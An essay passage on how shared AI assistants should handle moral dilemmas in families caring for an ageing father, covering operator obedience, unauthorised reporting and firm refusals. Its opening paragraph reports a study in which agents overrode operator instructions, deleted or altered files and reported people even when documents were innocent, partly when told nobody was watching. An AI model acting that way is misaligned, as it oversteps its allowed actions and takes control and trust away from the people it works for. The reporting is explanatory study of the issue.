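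The agents also misbehaved when nothing was wrong, so conscience doesn't seem to fully explain their behavior. Across all the models, 19% of runs with innocent documents included an override, compared with 48% of runs with evidence of wrongdoing. A good whistleblower also wouldn't delete or alter files. The scenarios were artificial, and the agents' instructions included a statement that nobody would monitor their output, which may have affected the results. Keluskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-5-mini behaved differently because OpenAI trains its models to put the operator's instructions above other text. They claim that people who use an agent should be able to predict what it will do, not that obedience is always best.

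While sorting invoices for Elena and Marco, the assistant might find a note from the care agency about bruises on their father's arms. It should tell both siblings at once and encourage them to speak to their father and a doctor. If it reported the visitor to the police without asking, it could ruin an innocent person over an injury from a fall. Anthropic's 2026 constitution says that Claude should, for now, basically rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorisation, because its judgement is not yet good enough and society has no established way to handle such reports. The case is harder if the people instructing the assistant are the abusers. An assistant that never reports anything outside the family can at least refuse to help them, but this may not be enough to protect the father.

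### Firm answers and the risk of a single arbiter

A shared assistant should not treat every question as open. If Elena asked it to write a letter falsely telling her father that his building was closing, so that he would move, it should refuse. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) proposes a system with a universal moral threshold that rules out some positions altogether but lets different cultures and institutions weigh considerations differently within it. Yaacov objects to systems that add up scores from several moral theories, because good deliberation often changes people's understanding of what they are scoring. In his example, a robot cares for a man with severe cognitive impairment who is resisting urgent treatment. The robot combines minimal sedation, gentle guidance and reassurance instead of following a single theory.

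Yaacov's example has a middle course that most theories can accept, but many dilemmas do not. The idea of a threshold is still sound, and it does not require a neutral standpoint. Deceiving their father is wrong under both siblings' frameworks, since it dishonours him as a parent and takes away his choice. An assistant can be firm on such points by giving reasons that each sibling already accepts. It should still refuse when one framework permits the act, for example if a son believes that family honour entitles him to lock his father in. Its developer should admit that this refusal takes a moral side.

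The case against firmness is that a popular assistant gives similar advice everywhere. A priest or social worker who gives one-sided advice affects only a few dozen families, and the priest in the next town may disagree. If ten million families asked the assistant about an ageing parent and a slight bias in its answers changed the decision of one family in fifty, 200,000 parents would live somewhere different as a result. No family would see the pattern, and people whose tradition was declining could not point to a single decision that had caused it.

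An assistant that only gives advice is not fully an external arbiter, because Elena and Marco can ignore it. It becomes more like one if people stop looking elsewhere, or if it books the visitors and pays the rent. Avoiding firm answers would not remove the risk, because the assistant's wording and choice of questions can also influence millions of families. It is more useful to keep the list of firm answers short, publish it with reasons, and let outsiders test how the models apply it. Families should also be able to choose among assistants with different rules, within limits that protect people outside the conversation, such as the father. If Elena thinks the assistant has misdescribed filial duty, she can correct it in her own conversation, but she currently has no comparable way to correct what it tells everyone else.
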